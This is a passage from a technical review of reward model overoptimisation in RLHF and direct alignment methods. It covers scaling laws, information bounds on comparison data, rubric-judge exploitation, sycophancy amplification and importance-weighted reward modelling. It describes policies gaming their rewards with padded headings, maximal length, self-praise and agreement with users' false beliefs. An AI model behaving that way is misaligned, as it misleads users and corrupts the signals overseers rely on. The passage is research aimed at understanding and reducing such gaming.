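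With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, larger datasets gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a simple trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and larger ones did not pass this threshold with noticeably less data. New comparisons helped much more than extra training steps. Guessing gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and going over the same 2,000 four times reduced it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. But a larger random sample adds labels in every region, so these results can't show how much of the benefit came from the regions that had the fewest.

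Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a larger penalty acted like stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

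### Why simple noise is not enough

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest version, which Gao and colleagues call regressional, is the optimiser's curse with the same noise on every response. Let $X$ be the gold reward and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is

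$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;\hat{x}.$$

The fraction is the reliability, and it is always positive. If it is 0.2, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.2 points of gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Since gold reward did fall in their experiments, something other than this kind of noise must have caused the drop.

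Their main explanation is that the policy moves outside the region where the reward model's patterns hold, as when longer answers stop being better. They attribute most of $\beta$ to such failures, and treat simple noise as a reason $\alpha$ is lower for gold reward than for proxy reward. The formula also fails if some scores are noisier than others. In the example of 1,000 candidates, every error is normal and independent of the true reward, but the errors have a wider spread in one group than in the other, and true reward declines from $n = 30$ to $n = 300$. Noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution can also break the formula. A falling gold curve therefore rules out uniform normal noise as the sole explanation, but a learned shortcut and unevenly reliable scores can both produce one.

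The distinction matters for collecting new labels. If a developer retrains the reward model $k$ times on fresh labels while the policy covers the same total distance $d$, the fitted curve implies an increase in final gold reward of

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

The increase comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, and any loss from simple noise does not change. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. The derivation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds.

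### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model for an optimiser to exploit, but they still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity, and set the KL penalty at seven strengths. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

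The win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length raised some win rates but did not remove the decline, so length wasn't the only feature involved.

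Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. The preference data contain two comparisons, both between the first two responses, and each response wins once. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy makes those two responses equally likely. A policy can do this by giving each of them half its probability, or by giving almost all its probability to the third response and splitting the rest equally between the first two. The loss doesn't penalise the second policy because neither comparison includes the third response.

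They also trained small networks on a single preference in an artificial task. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data and made the labelled ones less likely, including the preferred one. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model that overrates an unfamiliar response does no harm until the policy samples that response. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an overrated response becomes more likely straight away. The artificial task shows that this can happen without a large language model, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline in the summarisation runs had the same cause.

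### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

These experiments do not show how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit from the information in the comparisons, which applies to any method of fitting a reward model to them.

In their model, each possible response $i$ has a true reward $R_i$. These rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here $\sigma$ is not the logistic function). A prompt makes some responses relevant, and each response has probability $p$ of belonging to this set, $A$. The dataset records verdicts on a set $E$ of at most $M$ pairs. A base policy chooses from $A$ without any information about rewards, so its average true reward is $\mu$. The trained policy $\pi$ can use all the verdicts, but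 its average KL divergence from the base policy can be at most $K$ nats. Its gain $\Delta(\pi)$ is its average true reward minus $\mu$, and

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. One concerns the divergence. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen response is a normal variable whose average is $\mu$. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much a shift of $K$ nats can raise that average. For every $t > 0$,

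$$\Delta(\pi) \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model shows that this is about the right size. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the highest of $n$ standard normal values averages at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and gets close to that figure as $n$ grows, while the divergence grows like $\log n$.

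The other bound concerns missing labels. A set of $M$ pairs contains at most $2M$ different responses. Since rewards are independent, the verdicts give no information about responses outside those pairs, so choosing one of them yields an expected reward of $\mu$, which is no gain. At best, a policy can choose the response with the highest reward among the labelled responses that are relevant to the prompt. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average, and the highest of that many normal rewards exceeds $\mu$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on average. The 1 inside the logarithm allows for falling back on an unlabelled response.

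With $M = 30{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, for instance, the limit from the labels is $3.6\sigma$, and the policy would need at least 6.4 nats of divergence to reach it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to $4.2\sigma$, but doubling it to $7.2\sigma$ would take about 200 million times as many. Adding comparisons of this kind therefore soon has very little effect, as does increasing the divergence once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$.

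Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit. Their method picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair. The gain is at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, and for large $K$ and $M$ the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels change only the constant in the lower bound.

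The theory predicts that true reward will plateau rather than fall as the policy gets more freedom to diverge. The proxy in the lower-bound proof scores each response at its expected true reward given the verdicts, so all unlabelled responses score $\mu$ and optimisation does not favour them. For true reward to fall, the proxy has to score some responses above their expected true reward, as the unshrunk scores did among the 1,000 candidates. Missing labels limit how much true reward a policy can gain, and overestimated scores can then reduce that gain.

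To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. They increased the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$.

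For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten training sets. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the two are hard to tell apart over this range. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%, so the returns to more labels clearly diminish fast. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better than $\log M$. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fits were looser, and $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the 8,192 samples that approximates KL-penalised training.

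These fits support the formula as a description more than they confirm the mechanism in the proof. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalise to unlabelled responses. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated and represents generalisation only through $p$, the chance that a labelled response is also relevant to another prompt. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. For all four prompts that the researchers inspected, they had a longer tail on the low side. The formula still worked, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on the exact distribution. Nobody has yet tested it with human judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

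The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs in $E$ has no information about their rewards. This excludes adaptive collection, which could be considerably more efficient but which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. With error-free labels on a single prompt, 30,000 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 244 responses, but a knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons finds the best of 30,001. The tournament pairs winners with winners, which the assumption rules out.

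### The same divergence with rubrics

Proxy and gold scores also diverge when a policy is trained on rubric rewards, even though it isn't exploiting gaps in a set of preference labels. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

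On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 points to 44. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Almost all of the training judge's mistakes favoured the policy. At step 600 on the medical questions, 41.5% of all criteria were marked as met by the training judge alone, and 2.5% by the stronger judge alone. Many answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. On the scientific questions, every late answer reached the maximum length. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would move its whole curve up or down but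 could not make it fall while the training judge's curve rose. They accept that the stronger judge's errors could still have changed along with the policy.

Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the same trick doesn't reliably earn a reward. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the scientific ones. In most cases they trained only one model per setting, so the smaller of these gains could be due to chance. The method made little difference to the peak scores and only slowed the decline that followed. On the scientific questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when the full rubric applied at every step.

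## How far missing labels explain overoptimisation

A bad policy can score well because annotators never judged responses like the ones it produces, or because the reward model would have misjudged those responses however many labels it had. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data. They hypothesise, however, that any single score compresses a complicated set of human aims, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Liu and colleagues also describe reward hacking as a shift in distribution and as a result of misspecification.

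The explanation from missing labels combines five claims:

1. The policy can reach a region with few labels.
2. The reward model makes larger errors there.
3. Some of those errors are upward.
4. Optimisation moves the policy to the overrated responses.
5. Labels in that region would have prevented the fall in true reward.

The first four claims describe how a policy could come to exploit a gap in the labels. Showing that the gap caused the harm also requires the fifth, because the reward model might have made the same mistakes even with plenty of labels.

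### Reaching a region with few labels

How thin the labels can be depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose it produces some kind of response half the time, while the reference policy does so with probability $p$. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}.$$

If annotators have compared 30,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, they have read 60,000 responses. At a divergence of 2 nats, $p$ must be at least 0.46%, so the labels should include about 275 responses of this kind. Nearly all of them would be paired with a different kind of response, so the average reward gap between the two kinds would have a standard error of about 0.12 points. At 5 nats, $p$ can be as low as one in 88,000, and the labels may include no examples.

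Missing labels are therefore a weak explanation for a policy that goes wrong in half its responses after moving only 2 nats from the reference policy, but a plausible one after 5 nats. However, the calculation assumes random sampling from the reference policy. If pairs are chosen by a rule instead, the labels can have gaps at any divergence.

### Larger errors, and upward ones

Reward models were less accurate on translated summaries, and AI judges were less accurate on answers from newer models, which supports the claim that errors grow outside the labelled region. But missing labels do not always do much harm. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost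 as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%), while a 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with them 62.4% of the time. A large enough model could evidently apply what it had learned to a subject with no labels, at least for summaries that no policy had optimised against its score.

Overoptimisation also requires errors that make the reward too high, and these occur on familiar responses too. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. The reward model therefore overrated length, even though small edits would have left most summaries similar to the labelled ones.

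### Finding the overrated responses

A policy can learn to produce an overrated response only if it produces one during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by biasing an AI judge towards particular wording, formatting, tone or self-praise in separate runs on two datasets. Policies exploited the wording and self-praise biases on both datasets, but did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the formatting bias on HealthBench. The paper suggests those behaviours were too rare for the policies to discover in the time available.

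For missing labels to explain overoptimisation, an overrated response has to be rare enough for annotators to miss it but common enough for the policy to produce it during training. Both are possible because training usually samples far more responses than annotators read. If the reference policy writes a response once in 100,000 tries, 60,000 labelled responses will probably not include it, but a training run of a million samples will produce it about ten times. The policy can also reach overrated responses gradually. For example, a policy that has learned to write slightly longer answers is more likely to write very long ones.

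The same experiment shows that exploitation doesn't require missing labels, since the policies exploited biases that the researchers had built into the judge. The rubric-trained policies that Yang and colleagues studied also overoptimised without missing labels.

### Early evidence that more labels would have helped

The oldest evidence for the fifth claim comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. The researchers normally kept collecting labels on new clips as the agent improved, but in one variant they collected all the labels at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Rater error cannot explain this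 result, because the preferences in this variant were simulated from the game's real score.

The Pong result isn't quite overoptimisation, although the timing of the labels clearly mattered. An untrained agent loses almost every point, so an agent that neither wins nor loses points has improved its true score. Early clips would have shown many lost points and hardly any won ones, and the reward model had apparently learned that losing is bad without learning that winning is good. The missing labels kept the agent from discovering better play, much as Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that true reward will plateau rather than fall. More generally, though, Christiano and colleagues say that labels collected during training stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

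A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), came closer to showing that missing labels do harm. The researchers gave agents recordings of expert play as well as preference labels. In Private Eye, agents trained on both did much worse than agents that only imitated the recordings, even though the simulated preference labels reflected the true score. This did not happen when the researchers added automatic labels that preferred clips of expert play to clips of the agent's early play. Agents with and without these labels had the same recordings, so the extra labels made the difference. But the automatic labels added about 1,000 to the full schedule of 6,800, so the number of labels changed as well as the clips they covered.

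Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

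The researchers noted that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. The experiment does not separate the effects of these limitations. In another test, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The held-out pairs came from the same range of summaries as the labelled data, so neither result shows what would have helped the model score summaries from a heavily optimised policy.

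"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also found overoptimisation with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models and at a much lower level. ROUGE is not fitted to preference labels, so missing labels cannot explain its failure. Optimising a poor measure is therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, but this result doesn't show how much missing labels contributed to it in the learned reward models.

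### Errors that remain when labels are plentiful

Reward models can also misjudge features that are common in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, increasing one of these features while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness.

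Lists and jargon both appeared in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Where only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred lists about as strongly as people did, so they had learned a preference that people actually have. The 54.4% preference for jargon, by contrast, corresponds to only about 0.18 points of reward, and annotators may have chosen technical answers partly because those answers contained better information.

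The data probably contain few pairs that differ only in their use of jargon. If so, this error involves selection, even though many labelled responses contain jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the errors with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, because the corrected models penalised both too heavily.

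This shows that more data can remove part of the error, but not that more human labels would. Nobody judged the new pairs, and the added feature always appeared in the losing answer, so the data trained the reward model to penalise it regardless of what people thought. The researchers also did not train a policy against either version, so they could not measure the effect on overoptimisation.

### When the annotators' preferences are the problem

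Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, rule out missing labels by assuming that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any reward. They ask when training will still make a policy more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

For a prompt $x$ that expresses such a belief, a response $a$ endorses it and a response $c$ doesn't. Only mixed pairs, which contain one response of each kind, can show which kind annotators prefer. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins,

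$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a,c}\left[\log\frac{P(a \succ c \mid x)}{P(c \succ a \mid x)}\right],$$

with both responses drawn from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds equals $r(x,a)-r(x,c)$, so $B(x)$ is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. When it is positive, light optimisation makes agreement more common.

A slight preference among annotators can change the policy substantially. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and annotators prefer the agreeing response in 55% of judgements on every mixed pair. The reward gap is then 0.2 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, and the policy agrees 65% of the time. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

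The statistic can be negative even if annotators usually prefer agreement. For example, annotators might prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because a few corrections are very persuasive. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so light optimisation reduces agreement.

If the reward model cannot represent the annotators' preferences exactly, $B(x)$ must be large enough to outweigh the model's errors. Suppose all the true and predicted preference rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by an average of two percentage points. Shapira and colleagues' bound then guarantees a positive reward gap only if $B(x)$ exceeds 0.22. The 55% preference in the earlier example falls just short of that threshold.

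Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on how true reward is defined. If it is whatever the annotators prefer, a reward model trained on unlimited data has no error, and the policy is producing what they want. If it is helping users hold accurate beliefs, the annotators are wrong and the policy amplifies their error. Experiments with a gold reward model do not include this kind of rater error.

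Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

That result supports the account of what optimisation does with a reward gap, but it does not show that annotators caused the gap. Real reward models learn from limited data, which could also cause one. The researchers also instructed a language model to agree or disagree, so some responses may have been unlike anything annotators had labelled.

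Evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic answers is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work that found people favoured responses matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. The prompts in that test expressed opinions instead of making factual errors, so the results do not directly conflict.

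Annotators may also favour agreement because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that policies become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. This would combine rater error with selection, since the people most likely to hold a false belief would be the ones judging responses to it. Assigning prompts to independent annotators could reduce the bias without requiring more labels.

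Annotators' working conditions might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distress could shift people's judgements in a consistent direction. If annotators normally split evenly between two answers but choose the more comforting one 70% of the time when under strain, and 30% of the labels come from people under strain, the recorded preference for the comforting answer will approach 56% as labels accumulate. They propose ways to test for this shift but have not yet measured it.

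### Correcting one bias can expose another

If a reward model overrates long answers, an obvious fix is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can lead a policy to exploit something else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, with three strengths of length penalty and four runs at each. Without a penalty, the policy's confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. These were the results without a penalty and with the strongest one:

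| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the policy had not simply lost its knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. At least part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Qualifications add length, so a length penalty would train the policy to drop them even if confidence did not affect the reward model's score.

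Every run used the same reward model, so its labels, annotators and capacity cannot explain why the runs differed. Any of these could explain why the reward model favoured confident answers, if it did. Lamparth and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against treating overoptimisation as a single error that a developer can remove, but it does not show where the errors came from.

The damage may also not show up in the data developers use to check a fix. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length on five reward models. On one benchmark, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models ended up penalising length, three of them more strongly than they had originally rewarded it. Best-of-n chooses between responses to the same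 prompt, so this error affects its choices.

No score computed on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it or overcorrecting it, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The proof changes only the reference policy, keeping the evaluation set and rewards the same, and the optimised policies have different outcomes. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine responses from the policy trained on the corrected reward. These responses often have the fewest labels, so missing labels can hide an error even when they did not cause it.

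### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct test would hold the number of labels fixed and change only which responses they compare. Researchers would fit a reward model to, say, 30,000 comparisons between reference responses and train a policy against it until true reward fell. They would then replace 6,000 of the comparisons with new ones between reference responses and responses from late in the policy's training. A control dataset would instead use equally unusual responses that the policy does not produce. The researchers would fit a reward model to each dataset, train a policy against it, and measure true reward at several divergences. The judges of true reward would be more careful than the annotators and would have supplied none of the labels.

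Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause of the decline | Labels moved to the policy's responses | Labels moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | Little or no decline | Similar decline |
| Rater error | Similar decline | Similar decline |
| Limited capacity | Smaller decline, but less accurate scores for reference responses | Similar decline |

If both moves helped equally, greater variety would explain the improvement better than the location of the labels. If there are several causes, it would help to repeat the experiment with more careful annotators and with a larger reward model. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in human win rate takes about 1,600 judgements per policy, which is modest compared with the number of training labels.

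The main complication is that a new reward model may lead the policy to a different region with few labels. True reward would then fall again, which could be mistaken for the effect of rater error. Researchers would need to check where the second decline happened, and perhaps move labels again, before drawing a conclusion.

Christiano and colleagues' early-labels variant comes close to this design, since it changed the timing of label collection and the true score was available. But besides coming from a different part of the distribution, clips from the start of training show an unskilled agent doing little of interest, so each label may carry less information than a later one. Judging games also lacks the ambiguity of judging text.

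*RENEW* (2026) fixes the budget at 10,000 preference labels and compares active selection with a baseline that uses the same number of labels at each training step. When it fine-tunes an existing model, uncertainty is highest where the original data had poor coverage, so active selection collects labels there. However, these preferences train a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, rather than a reward model for text.

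*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) also studies how to choose what to label when the number of labels is limited. Here the labels are numerical rewards for states in a game. In its test across five Breakout datasets, selected labels beat a baseline with no reward labels. That comparison shows that having some labels helps, but it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing which states to label.

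For language models, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) provides an unusually informative comparison. It tests two training methods, SELM and COPO, of which COPO explores a broader range of responses. Each method used either a small or a large reward model to label its responses. The scores are win rates on a chat benchmark, adjusted for length:

| Labeller | SELM | COPO (broader range) |
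|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters | 34.67% | 35.54% |
| 8 billion parameters | 39.21% | 41.78% |

Switching to the method with broader coverage added 0.9 points with the weak labeller and 2.6 with the strong one. Switching to the strong labeller added 4.5 points with the narrower method and 6.2 with the broader one. Label accuracy therefore mattered more than coverage here, though coverage helped more when the labels were accurate. But the methods differ in more than coverage, the labels came from AI models, and the results don't show whether true reward fell during training.

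*AIR* (2025) keeps half of the responses on-policy and varies whether they are chosen or rejected. In one dataset, every chosen response came from the policy's own starting model and every rejected one from other models. A second dataset reversed this. Both gave considerably worse results than a mixture in which either source could win. The paper suggests that the policy learned to recognise a response's source instead of its quality. Labelling the right responses may therefore help little if the pairs contain such a shortcut. The arrangements could also have changed the quality gap within each pair, and DPO lowers the probability of the policy's own responses when they are always rejected.

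Many other studies compare on-policy with off-policy data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), for example, reports better results with on-policy data, but differences in response quality can confound such comparisons. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base model from the Mistral family learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own, while two instruction-tuned models learned more from their own. The stronger model's responses were both better and further from the policy. To isolate the effect of distance from the policy, researchers would have to match the datasets on response quality as well as number of labels.

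## Reweighting the labels already collected

Collecting new labels on a policy's responses takes time and money. A cheaper option is to reuse the existing labels and give some of them more weight when fitting the reward model. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000, weights each labelled pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the policy that generated it.

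Suppose the labelled pairs came from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward model should fit pairs from the current policy $\pi$. The expected loss under $\pi$ adds up the loss on every possible pair times the probability of that pair. Multiplying and dividing each term by the pair's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[\ell_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,\ell_\theta\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

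where $\ell_\theta$ is the reward model's loss on a pair. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is the same whichever policy wrote the answers, so it cancels. A developer who still has both policies can calculate $w$ for every labelled pair without new samples or labels.

In the earlier example, people like answers of 300 words best, but the reward model is linear in length. If 90% of the labelled pairs compare 100 words with 300 and the rest compare 300 with 500, the model learns to favour longer answers. Suppose training has reversed these proportions in the policy's output. Reweighting the labels to match gives the first kind of pair a weight of 0.11 and the second a weight of 9, which changes the fitted value of each extra 200 words from +0.78 to −0.78. The model now predicts that 68% of people prefer 300 words to 500, close to the true 73%. But it also predicts that 68% prefer 100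 words to 300, when only 27% do. Reweighting has moved the error to comparisons that are now rare in the policy's output, and the developer will have to reweight again if the policy starts writing short answers.

If the reward model could express the true reward everywhere, weighting would only add noise.

### How a few pairs come to carry most of the weight

The noise can be severe. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size,

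$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an estimate of the same precision. It equals the number of pairs when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single pair has all the weight.

If the reference policy writes a 2,000-word answer once in 10,000 tries, about seven of 33,000 labelled pairs will contain one. If the optimised policy writes one 45% of the time, reweighting the labels to match the optimised policy gives each of those seven pairs a weight of about 2,470 and every other pair a weight of 0.31. The seven pairs then account for 63% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 18.

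It makes sense to weight those seven verdicts heavily because they are the only evidence about long answers, but such a small sample can easily be misleading. If 70% of people prefer the short answer, there is a 13% chance that most of the seven verdicts favour the long one.

The same thing happens when the policy changes in many small ways. If the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, $n$ labelled pairs have an effective sample size of about $n e^{-4K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats. For 30,000 pairs, this gives:

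| KL divergence (nats) | Effective sample size | Weight carried by the heaviest 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,060 | 18% |
| 1 | 550 | 37% |
| 2 | 10 | 69% |
| 3 | Less than 1 | 87% |

These figures describe the average over unlimited pairs. At 2 nats, a developer who calculated $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 30,000 actual pairs would typically get a figure near 100, because the sample would lack the very rare pairs with the largest weights. The usual diagnostic therefore overstates the effective sample size when the problem is worst.

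### Pairs that are missing from the data

A weight multiplies the loss on a labelled pair, so it has no effect where there are no labelled pairs. In the same example, 20% of the optimised policy's pairs consist of two long answers. The reference policy would produce such a pair once in 100 million pairs, and the dataset contains none, so no choice of weights can show which of two long answers people prefer.

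Importance weighting formally requires only that the reference policy could have produced any response the current policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models meet this condition because they give every possible response a positive probability. Meeting it guarantees a correct result with unlimited labels, but a developer with 33,000 pairs would need about 3,000 times as many to expect even one pair of long answers.

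The average weight gives a partial warning. It should be 1, but in this example it is 0.83. The shortfall of 0.17 is roughly the share of the policy's pairs that are missing from the sample.

Even the formal condition can fail if a rule decides which responses to pair. In the example where nobody compares prose with lists, no weighting can determine the offset between them.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

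Ackermann and colleagues added importance weighting to RLHF in a method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It is based on their point that a misspecified reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses is usually no longer the best fit once the policy has changed. Standard training therefore generally updates the policy in the wrong direction, even with unlimited labels, and may never reach the best policy.

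Ideally, a developer would refit the reward model after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. OCRM works in stages instead:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it, usually on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Calculate each labelled pair's weight under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with those weights.
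4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and the network that predicts future reward, and return to step 2.

The paper also bounds the error of the weighted fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could achieve there by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

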